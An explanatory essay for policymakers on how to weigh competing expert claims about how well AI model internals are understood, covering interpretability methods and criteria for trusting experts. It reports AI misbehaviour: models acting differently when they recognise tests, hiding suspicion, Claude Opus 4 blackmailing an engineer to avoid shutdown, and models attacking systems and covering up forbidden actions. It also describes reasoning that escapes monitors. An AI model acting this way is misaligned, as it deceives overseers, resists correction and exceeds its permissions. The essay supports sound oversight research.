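# How non-experts and policymakers can judge competing expert claims about AI internals

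## What it means to understand a model, and what opacity means

The internals of an AI model are the numbers inside it that it uses to compute its answers. Experts disagree about how well anyone understands them. Some tell legislators and journalists that there is no great mystery in a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others, many of them employees of the companies that build the models, say nobody knows how they work. This disagreement can affect how laws treat AI systems. A US Senate policy roadmap, which Dean Ball quotes in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, warned that where the law demands a clear understanding of an automated system, "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable". Yet few legislators or journalists can check what the experts tell them, and much of the disagreement arises because experts use the word "understand" to make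 several different claims.

### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula that takes in text as numbers and returns a probability for each word that might come next. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a further step such as replacing a negative total with zero. Take a neuron with two inputs and the weights 3 and −1. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the total is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the neuron passes on 5. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2, the total is −0.5, which the neuron replaces with 0. The 5 and the 0 are activations, the numbers the network produces while it runs. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same whatever the user types.

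No engineer chooses the weights. They start out random, as Ball explains, so the network's first predictions are worthless. The training program then feeds in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the word that comes next, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that word more probable, and shifts the weight accordingly. After trillions of words, the network completes "peanut butter and" with "jelly", an example from *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote for policymakers. Later rounds of training, which turn the predictor into a helpful assistant, also work by shifting weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they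 are built". The developer sets the conditions, and training produces the detailed structure.

This is why a company can read every number in its model without knowing what the numbers do. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have stated exactly what each number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a purpose. Nobody chose a language model's numbers that way. On the usual account, a single neuron doesn't mean much by itself either. An Anthropic information sheet compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly carry meaning only in combination, and adds that nobody knows how this particular alphabet fits together. Measuring everything doesn't solve this problem. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (James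 Henry, 2026) notes that biologists have had the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals. Its specialists are a small minority among AI experts. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 about one person worked in the field for every thousand working to make AI more capable. Every leading developer now has an interpretability team, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

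Most testing of models is black-box testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and reads outputs but can't see what happens in between. In white-box testing, the tester can also examine the model's weights and activations. Black-box testing may fall short when the worry is deception. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is not useless but is "very obviously unreliable".

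However, "black box" has a second use, and the two cause much confusion. Henry, who is not a full-time researcher, describes a university event in 2026 at which the physicist Barak Shoshany told the audience that AIs are black boxes because no one fully understands how they work. Henry had come to give a talk arguing that AI is not a black box, by which he meant that anyone who holds the weights can look inside, while a customer who only sends and receives text cannot. He agreed with Shoshany that nobody fully understands what is inside.

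### Six levels of understanding

Specialists met this ambiguity before the chatbots arrived. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated the transparency of a whole model from that of its parts and that of the method that trained it. For today's disputes a finer division is useful. Someone who says that people understand a model may mean any of six things:

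1. The developers know how they built and trained it. They can say, for instance, that they started from random weights and adjusted them until the network predicted the next word well.
2. They can read every number in it. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can print the activation of any neuron while the model answers a question.
3. Researchers have matched some internal parts to concepts. Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one Claude model that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers amplified the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.
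4. Researchers can trace the cause of one output. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model activated a "Texas" pattern, which together with "capital" led to "Austin".
5. Researchers can detect a named dangerous property if it is present. A test for a tendency to exploit loopholes, say, would raise the alarm on a model that has the tendency.
6. Researchers can show that the property is absent. They would have to establish, for instance, that no input whatever leads the model to give working instructions for a biological weapon.

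These claims need not be established in order. A black-box test may expose a dangerous tendency in a model even if nobody has traced how the model produced any of its outputs. But safety decisions tend to depend on the later claims, and there is less evidence for them.

Even the first claim needs qualification, because knowing how a model is trained is different from knowing why the training works. Lipton noted that researchers could not guarantee that the training methods for neural networks would succeed on a new problem. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that computer scientists still struggle to explain why some models do so well on data they were not trained on.

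The third and fourth claims are true only of parts of a model. The search that found the bridge pattern identified more than 30 million such patterns, or features, in a medium-sized model, but Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The labels given to features can also mislead. ARI describes a feature that researchers had labelled "starts with the letter S" because it responded to "stream", "send" and "stair", but it very often failed to respond to "short".

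Tracing can reveal facts that no conversation with the model would. A group called Transluce investigated why a small model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and found strong activity in parts associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but added that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line conventional program. In another case, a Claude model described a calculation, and the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson told Fortune (2025) that his team's tools showed "no evidence at all" that the calculation had taken place.

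The fifth claim has some experimental support. Amodei reports an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. However, their success with a planted flaw does not establish how often they would miss one that developed unnoticed during training. Unless that miss rate is known, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no flaw.

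Showing absence is harder still. Suppose a model misbehaves catastrophically in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5 percent only once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A million clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of three in a million, which would mean 3,000 catastrophes over a billion real conversations. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which Shoshany's talk rightly questioned. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures from the learned algorithm itself, without having to observe one. Understanding at this level is still a research aim. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, calls the approach a "hoped-for pipeline" and lists the ingredients it would need.

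### How both speakers can be right

People who say "we understand these models" often mean the first two claims, while people who say "nobody understands them" often mean the last two. For example, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) writes in *The Black Box Myth*, "We know how LLMs work: they associate words in a vast vector space". Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its interpretability team's web page, opens with the surprising fact, as it puts it, that "nobody really knows how they work internally", referring to language models.

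Salvaggio's sentence describes the general type of computation, which follows from how developers build and train the models. He does not claim that anyone can account for the particular weights. He says that how a model infers specific correlations from its training data remains opaque, and he grants that Amodei describes the inner workings accurately. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, can read the weights on its own computers, and has published explanations of parts of models, including the bridge and the Dallas example. Its sentence therefore makes sense as a denial that these partial explanations add up to a general account that would let someone rule out a danger, and on that reading both sentences are true.

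Salvaggio and Amodei still disagree about how much this opacity matters. Salvaggio holds that the black box is "about statistics, not ethics", and that the public should focus on how data is chosen and how the product is designed. Amodei worries that the part nobody can read may include a disposition to deceive. Distinguishing the meanings of "understand" clarifies this disagreement but does not settle it.

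Distinguishing between levels of understanding does not make every claim defensible. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. This was not true of large models at any level beyond the first two, and at those two there had been no problem to resolve. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the claim was false. Yudkowsky and Soares report that one partner of the firm, who had made the same claim to the Senate, conceded the point when pressed. They had heard of no correction to either government.

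### Three sources of opacity

A model may also be opaque for reasons that have little to do with its internals, and the remedy depends on the cause. *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by the audience's lack of technical training, and by the complexity of the system itself.

Giving outsiders access can remove the opacity that comes from secrecy. Companies withhold their training data, the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot's replies, and often their weights. Salvaggio writes of the rules that outsiders are not allowed to see, "That's not a black box. It's just a policy decision." Companies could publish what they withhold tomorrow or show it to an inspector, and a law could require them to.

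Teaching can reduce the opacity that comes from lack of training, at least partly. The philosopher Paul Humphreys allows for this in his definition of opacity, which the chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes. He defines a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. A model can thus be more opaque to a senator than to an engineer, and a good briefing will narrow the gap, though it can only bring the senator up to what the engineer knows.

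Only research can reduce the opacity caused by complexity, if anything can. Publication and teaching don't remove it, because people with full access and the best training face it too. A disclosure law would give an inspector the same numbers that the company's own staff can't explain, although outside researchers do need those numbers before they can help to explain them. How far research can get is disputed. Ball expects that some of what happens in a neural network will never have a rational explanation that humans can follow. In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, while Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). There is also no settled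 account of what the complexity consists in. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which of five common properties of such networks is sufficient for which kind of opacity.

### The non-expert's problem

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he called a working hypothesis. It contradicts the alphabet comparison. He argues that neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts mainly because of weak tools and flaws in early models. In a preliminary audit of one language model with public weights, his team estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons' poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) had one main function, and that only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand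 less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture.

The six levels help a little in comparing these estimates. Cammarata's percentage counts neurons with a recognisable job, but someone could know the job of every neuron and still not know how billions of operations combine to produce an answer. The 90 percent and 0.01 percent figures may therefore measure different things. But the two men also disagree about how much closer labelling neurons brings anyone to understanding the whole model, and the six levels don't resolve that disagreement.

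A non-expert is someone who must act on a claim about AI models but cannot check it first-hand, such as a legislator, official, journalist or citizen. When two qualified people disagree, a non-expert has no direct way to tell who is right. Testing Cammarata's figure would require running the model, collecting the inputs that activate its neurons and deciding what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns that the figure changes with that decision. Hilton's figure is no easier to test. Listening more closely to the arguments doesn't much help someone who cannot tell a sensible threshold from a convenient one, which is why the philosopher Alvin Goldman looked for evidence about the experts themselves. Cammarata and his colleagues have promised technical results on modern language models, but a legislator may have to vote before they appear and would need a specialist to interpret them.

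## What specialists say about the inside of current models

Cammarata and Hilton disagree about one set of measurements. The wider debate has about five positions. The people who hold them accept many of the same findings but disagree about what the findings are good for. Some of these people are specialists, while others, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Salvaggio, are commentators who draw on the specialists' work.

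### Amodei's case for full understanding

Amodei is the most hopeful. In April 2025 he argued that interpretability could become an "MRI for AI". A developer would scan a finished model for a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power, try to correct any it found through further training, and scan again. This is mainly a claim about the fifth of the six levels, detecting a named danger. He touches on the sixth, showing absence, when he suggests that researchers who could look inside a model might block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Today they can discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

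Amodei is optimistic because discoveries have come quickly. Researchers first found single neurons in image models that responded to cars or wheels. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of concepts, which slowed the work until researchers found a way to separate them. A year before he wrote, Amodei says, nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts in it. He considers the work urgent because AI is also advancing quickly. He expected systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how they work. He adds that opacity keeps the argument about danger from being resolved, because as long as nobody can observe a model planning a deception, those who fear one have mostly theoretical arguments, which only some people find compelling.

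The essay contains two dates that are easy to confuse. Amodei's five-to-ten-year bet ends between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had a nearer and looser goal, which was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that Anthropic has not reached its goal for interpretability. In September Amodei published a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls it a real reversal, because he had dismissed an earlier call for a pause as premature. In 2025 he had described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and slowing model development is one way for interpretability to win. In December the head of interpretability work on Claude still listed better tools for monitoring the model's internals as an urgent need.

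### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the progress that impressed Amodei came from a method called the sparse autoencoder. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers use to separate the concepts. It learns a long list of patterns and is trained to rebuild each activation by adding up as few of them as possible.

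Suppose a model had only two neurons, and the autoencoder had learned the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which appear in texts about dates, food and law respectively. It could rebuild the activation (3, 3) by adding three times the date pattern to three times the food pattern, or by using three times the law pattern alone. Because the autoencoder is trained to use few patterns, it would use the law pattern, and a researcher would conclude that the model was dealing with law. Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in this way.

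Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a set of patterns, and was disappointed with the results. They recall that they and others made the rebuilt activations more accurate without knowing what the remaining error, which was still considerable, meant. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a detector built on the patterns would do better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The method did reveal things that nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes people it knows facts about from people it doesn't. Anthropic researchers still described it as "a valuable tool" in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. The negative results concern cases in which researchers already know what they are looking for, where simpler methods usually do as well or better.

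### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it was turning to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, researchers pick a safety problem, find a version they can test on today's models, and try the simplest method first.

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, took the difference as a rough direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved at a rate of about 8 percent. The researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the perfect score was misleading. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this one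 pair of prompts. The 8 percent figure needs some care because changing activations can itself change how a model behaves. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

The team says it made the change partly because progress towards full understanding had been disappointing and most existing techniques struggle with large models that work through long tasks. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off part of a model to learn what it does, other parts may compensate, so the disabled part looks less important than it is. The team also wants results within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities in every area within two to five years. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reported that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". In its milder joint statement, the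 team allows that ambitious work might succeed with more time and money.

One commenter under the announcement objected to the change, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that a ten-year horizon steers researchers away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps.

Anthropic's team has since made a similar turn. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey stresses the need for such work rather than the disappointment that DeepMind's team stressed. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden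 actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Lindsey also worries that black-box monitoring is getting weaker. Developers can often spot problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitoring it will require reading their activations.

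Both teams now work mainly on the fourth and fifth levels, tracing particular outputs and detecting particular dangers. Because they had been trying to achieve full understanding, their change of course is some evidence that it isn't close, though not that it is impossible.

### Turning an activation into text and back

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, is a good example of the newer tools. A sparse autoencoder leaves the researcher with patterns to label. This method produces English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a procedure with four steps:

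1. The researchers run Claude on a text, stop at one word and copy the activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The result is a long list of numbers.
2. They insert the list into a prompt for a second copy of Claude, the verbalizer, where a word would normally stand. The verbalizer writes a few short passages describing it.
3. A third, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
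4. The training program measures how far the two lists differ. It rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, adjusts the reconstructor to come closer next time, and repeats the process with other activations.

The reconstructor never sees the original numbers, so whatever it gets right must have come through the text. The researchers score the match as 1 − *E*/*E*₀, where *E* is the average squared error of the reconstruction and *E*₀ is the error they would get by guessing the average activation every time. If *E* is 3 and *E*₀ is 10, the score is 0.7. A perfect match would score 1, and the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of the sentences are true.

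The four steps don't reward true or even readable sentences. In some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on ordinary summaries. Another Claude model is given a passage and writes these summaries to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases, since the verbalizer starts out with one model's guesses about what a model's thoughts look like.

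They nevertheless report some successes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the user's message contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. In another experiment, Claude was writing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the verbalizer's text to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude changed its rhyme to match about half the time, which suggests that the text had captured some, but not all, of what the model was using.

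The method also detected suspicion that Claude didn't voice. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts showed Claude treating the situation as a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never said it suspected a test. The researchers found such signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

The researchers list many weaknesses. The verbalizer makes false claims about the passage at a substantial rate, and further training doesn't reduce it. For example, it may name a king who appears nowhere in a text about his dynasty. The researchers advise reading for general themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several words. They could check claims about the passage by reading it, but they could not check claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter for safety. The verbalizer might also infer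 things that the activation does not contain. The method can miss things too. In a test that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer's output showed less suspicion than Claude expressed openly, apparently because the researchers sampled only fifty words of each long response. Applying the method to every word is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand words.

The method therefore helps most with the third and fourth levels and begins to address the fifth. The Russian case is convincing because the researchers confirmed the text's explanation with separate evidence from the training data. A text that doesn't mention deception is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how often the verbalizer misses it.

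### The case against reverse-engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that the field has focused mainly on the wrong approach, trying to explain a model from its neurons upwards. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They argue that a large model is the same kind of complex system, and that it may contain no step-by-step process a person could grasp.

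Some specialists also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture fully. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. If that paragraph captured everything, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work. Whatever the explanation leaves out will tend to be the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

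Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's track record counts against it. Researchers once used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that replacing layers of the model with random numbers barely changed the maps, so they can't have shown much about what the model had learned. In another case, a neuron in a language model seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different collection of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how a model called Chinchilla did a single task, but their explanation fit less well when they slightly changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' requests.

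The argument from size gives strong reason to doubt that researchers can explain a model completely, and therefore that this route can reach the sixth level, but less reason to doubt that they can explain a single fault. The cause of the Russian answers can be stated in one sentence, which was useful even though it left out nearly everything else about the model. A year before that case, Hendrycks and Hiscott had described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", which now looks too harsh.

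Hendrycks and Hiscott also want researchers to keep looking inside models. They favour a top-down approach, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was roughly this sort of pattern, so the DeepMind team's favourite example also supports the top-down approach. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement, evidently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for being open about the change and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

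### The case that almost nothing is known

Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. Their argument rests more on the kind of knowledge researchers have. Quantum physics won't help someone understand how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds, although every part of the car obeys it. Similarly, a person can know all about a model's weights and how training adjusts them and still be baffled by what the model does.

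Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers have matched some activations to concepts and traced some errors, concessions that fall at the third and fourth levels. But they note that most of this work concerns activations, which may show what a model is thinking without showing why. Each new generation of models is also much more complex than the last, so researchers could learn more every year and still fall behind. Even if researchers could read a model's thoughts, they would not automatically know how to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares still want far more funding for the research. They once advised a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way.

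### The case that the mystery is overstated

Some writers think that talk of mystery misleads the public. Salvaggio writes of language models in his newsletter, "We know why they write the text they do: it's the data." He discusses an earlier version of the blackmail test, which Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. The model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and in 84 percent of runs it threatened to expose him. News reports linked this to the idea that AI is a black box. Salvaggio replies that the testers had written a scenario with two options, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and that the model continued the story as its training data suggested.

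He also suspects that companies have a motive for encouraging an air of mystery. It makes their inability to control a product seem impressive, when they would ordinarily have to admit that the product is shoddy. The sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related argument at a 2026 conference. According to *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, she said that the industry blurs the line between what nobody can know about AI and what companies know but choose not to disclose.

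This is a useful warning about secrecy, but as an account of the internals, "it's the data" only reaches the first level, knowledge of how developers train models. Salvaggio uses it to explain both a test in which Claude reported a fraud and the one in which it turned to blackmail, so it could hardly have helped anyone predict which would happen. The cause of the Russian answers did lie in the training data, as Salvaggio would predict, but the researchers knew what to look for in the data only after they had examined the activations.

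### Where the dispute lies

Except for the writers who think the mystery is overstated, these groups agree that researchers understand some parts of some models, that nobody has a full account of any leading model, and that what goes on inside matters for safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the field had yet to solve. Specialists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and other institutions, including Nanda and Lindsey, co-wrote it.

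Specialists disagree about how useful it is to understand a model's internals only partly. Suppose that ordinary tests miss ten dangerous tendencies over the next few years and that tools for reading activations catch six of them. Nanda's team would count that as a large gain. Yudkowsky and Soares would focus on the other four, because they believe that one such tendency in a sufficiently capable system could be fatal. The two sides could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about this, because the answer depends on how bad a single miss would be.

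The other disagreement is about how fast interpretability is progressing relative to the models. New tools arrive quickly. During 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and the company's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes a more reliable version. But the models are also changing, and specialists have no agreed scale for comparing the two. Amodei points to the number of concepts and circuits that researchers have found, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field with the complete knowledge that engineers have of an ordinary program. Nanda and colleagues would measure progress by success at practical tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard rewards any technique that outperforms a black-box method, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the model.

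## Judging the speakers by outward signs

Non-experts can't settle these disputes by examining a model, but they can judge the speakers by outward signs, meaning evidence about an expert that a non-expert can check. These signs include what a speaker has studied, who pays them, whether their colleagues agree with them and whether their past predictions came true. Jurors already depend on such signs when two expert witnesses contradict each other.

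Philosophers have long asked how well such signs can help a layperson judge an expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender, and in 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001) is more hopeful, arguing in *Experts* that people who lack an expert's reasons for a claim may still have grounds of their own for thinking those reasons are good, or at least better than a rival's.

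### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by those who certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, but can watch how two experts respond to each other. If one offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never offers any, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more, even though the novice can't judge the rebuttals themselves. Goldman puts much less weight on quick and fluent answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. The method also requires the experts to respond to each other. Legislators often receive separate written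 statements instead, and a statement that gives only a conclusion leaves them nothing to compare.

The agreement of other experts counts only if they reached it at least partly on their own. A thousand followers who just repeat a guru's claim add no evidence for it, so a novice needs to know how the other experts came to agree as well as how many there are.

Degrees, posts and accreditations are appraisals by people who already have standing in a field. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because the certifiers must be satisfied that a trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that grants it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who doubted the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials. Interpretability is also a young field, and its leading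 researchers still disagree about which methods are worth using, so a degree or job in it doesn't certify mastery of an agreed body of knowledge.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. This gap doesn't justify ignoring every company study. If the drugs were comparable, about 62 of every 100 company studies would have avoided an unfavourable conclusion with nonprofit sponsors too, and company sponsorship would account for about 33 more. Companies may also sponsor studies of the drugs they have most reason to believe in. Goldman is more concerned about biases that a whole field shares, because agreement among colleagues then offers no protection. For example, researchers competing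 for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about which expert to trust. Some claims that only an expert can assess at first, such as a predicted eclipse or a proposed car repair, become easy for anyone to check later. If someone repeatedly gets such questions right, and each had many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can also vouch for others, including the people they train. But a novice seldom has access to the record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

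### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns similar ideas into a procedure for citizens. They should judge each speaker's expertise, honesty, and responsiveness to evidence and criticism. She ranks expertise by closeness to the question, so a scientist from another field counts for less than an active researcher in the relevant one, and the leading researchers count for most. Conflicts of interest, past deception or selective use of evidence may cast doubt on a speaker's honesty. Speakers are unresponsive if they avoid review by other scientists, or if they keep repeating a claim that others have refuted without answering the refutation. Citizens should then look for the consensus among the experts who meet all three criteria.

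Anderson applied the criteria to the claim that humans are warming the climate, and found that doing so is "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web". She also reports that public opinion lags behind the scientific consensus, so many people evidently don't apply the criteria or don't accept the result. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that applying them is so easy, because people who want to mislead can imitate the signs the criteria rely on.

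Goldman's novice watches a debate to see who has an answer. Anderson's responsiveness test is a useful addition because it covers what speakers do once critics have shown them to be wrong. A citizen can check this by following a speaker over months, but an official with a decision to make may not have that long.

### The claim that the black box had been "resolved"

A statement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is a good test case because people on both sides now agree that it was false. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Within days, the firm and a group of allies wrote to him in defence of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and concluded that this secured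 the integrity of open-source models. The firm then repeated the claim to the UK Parliament, and its partner Martin Casado repeated it to the US Senate.

The letter had impressive signatories, including Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others also signed it.

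Specialists rejected the claim outright. Nanda wrote that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado and Carmack both admitted the error. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes Carmack's explanation that he "hadn't proofread" the statement. He called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

The claim doesn't seem to have influenced the peers who received it. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that people typically describe a model's route to an answer as a black box, because it isn't always possible to trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The committee called the models "very complex and poorly understood", and warned that this could make it extremely difficult to fix a model that failed while connected to critical infrastructure.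 In these passages it relied on other witnesses and did not mention the firm's claim, so it is unclear whether it rejected the claim or overlooked it. A few months later, the House of Commons science committee went further in *Governance of AI*, calling the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI poses.

The Lords did use the firm's evidence on other subjects. They quoted its warning that large AI businesses must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel", and they recommended safeguards against regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve a few companies instead of the public. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had warned them of the same danger. The committee used the firm's evidence on this point, where independent witnesses agreed with it, but followed other witnesses on another, where they contradicted it. It was well placed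 to do this because it heard 41 expert witnesses, received more than 900 pages of written evidence and had a computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, as its adviser.

### What an official could have noticed

An official who had to brief a minister on the letter that afternoon would have had much less help. The clearest warning sign was the lack of any argument. The claim rested on "recent advancements", with no indication of which discovery had solved a problem that a whole research field was working on. The official didn't need to understand neural networks to ask which discovery it was and who had made it.

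The firm also had a clear interest, since it invests in AI companies and its sentence about black boxes removed an objection to the policy it wanted. In its *Written evidence on Large Language Models*, Andreessen Horowitz argued that "overbearing regulations" could hand Western leadership to China. It later made similar objections to US regulation. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), its co-founder Ben Horowitz called parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to a California senator that his AI safety bill would hinder innovation and investment. But the firm had the same interest when it warned about cartels, and the committee found good reason to share that concern. The firm's interest was a reason to check its claim about black boxes before relying on it, but not a reason to think the claim false.

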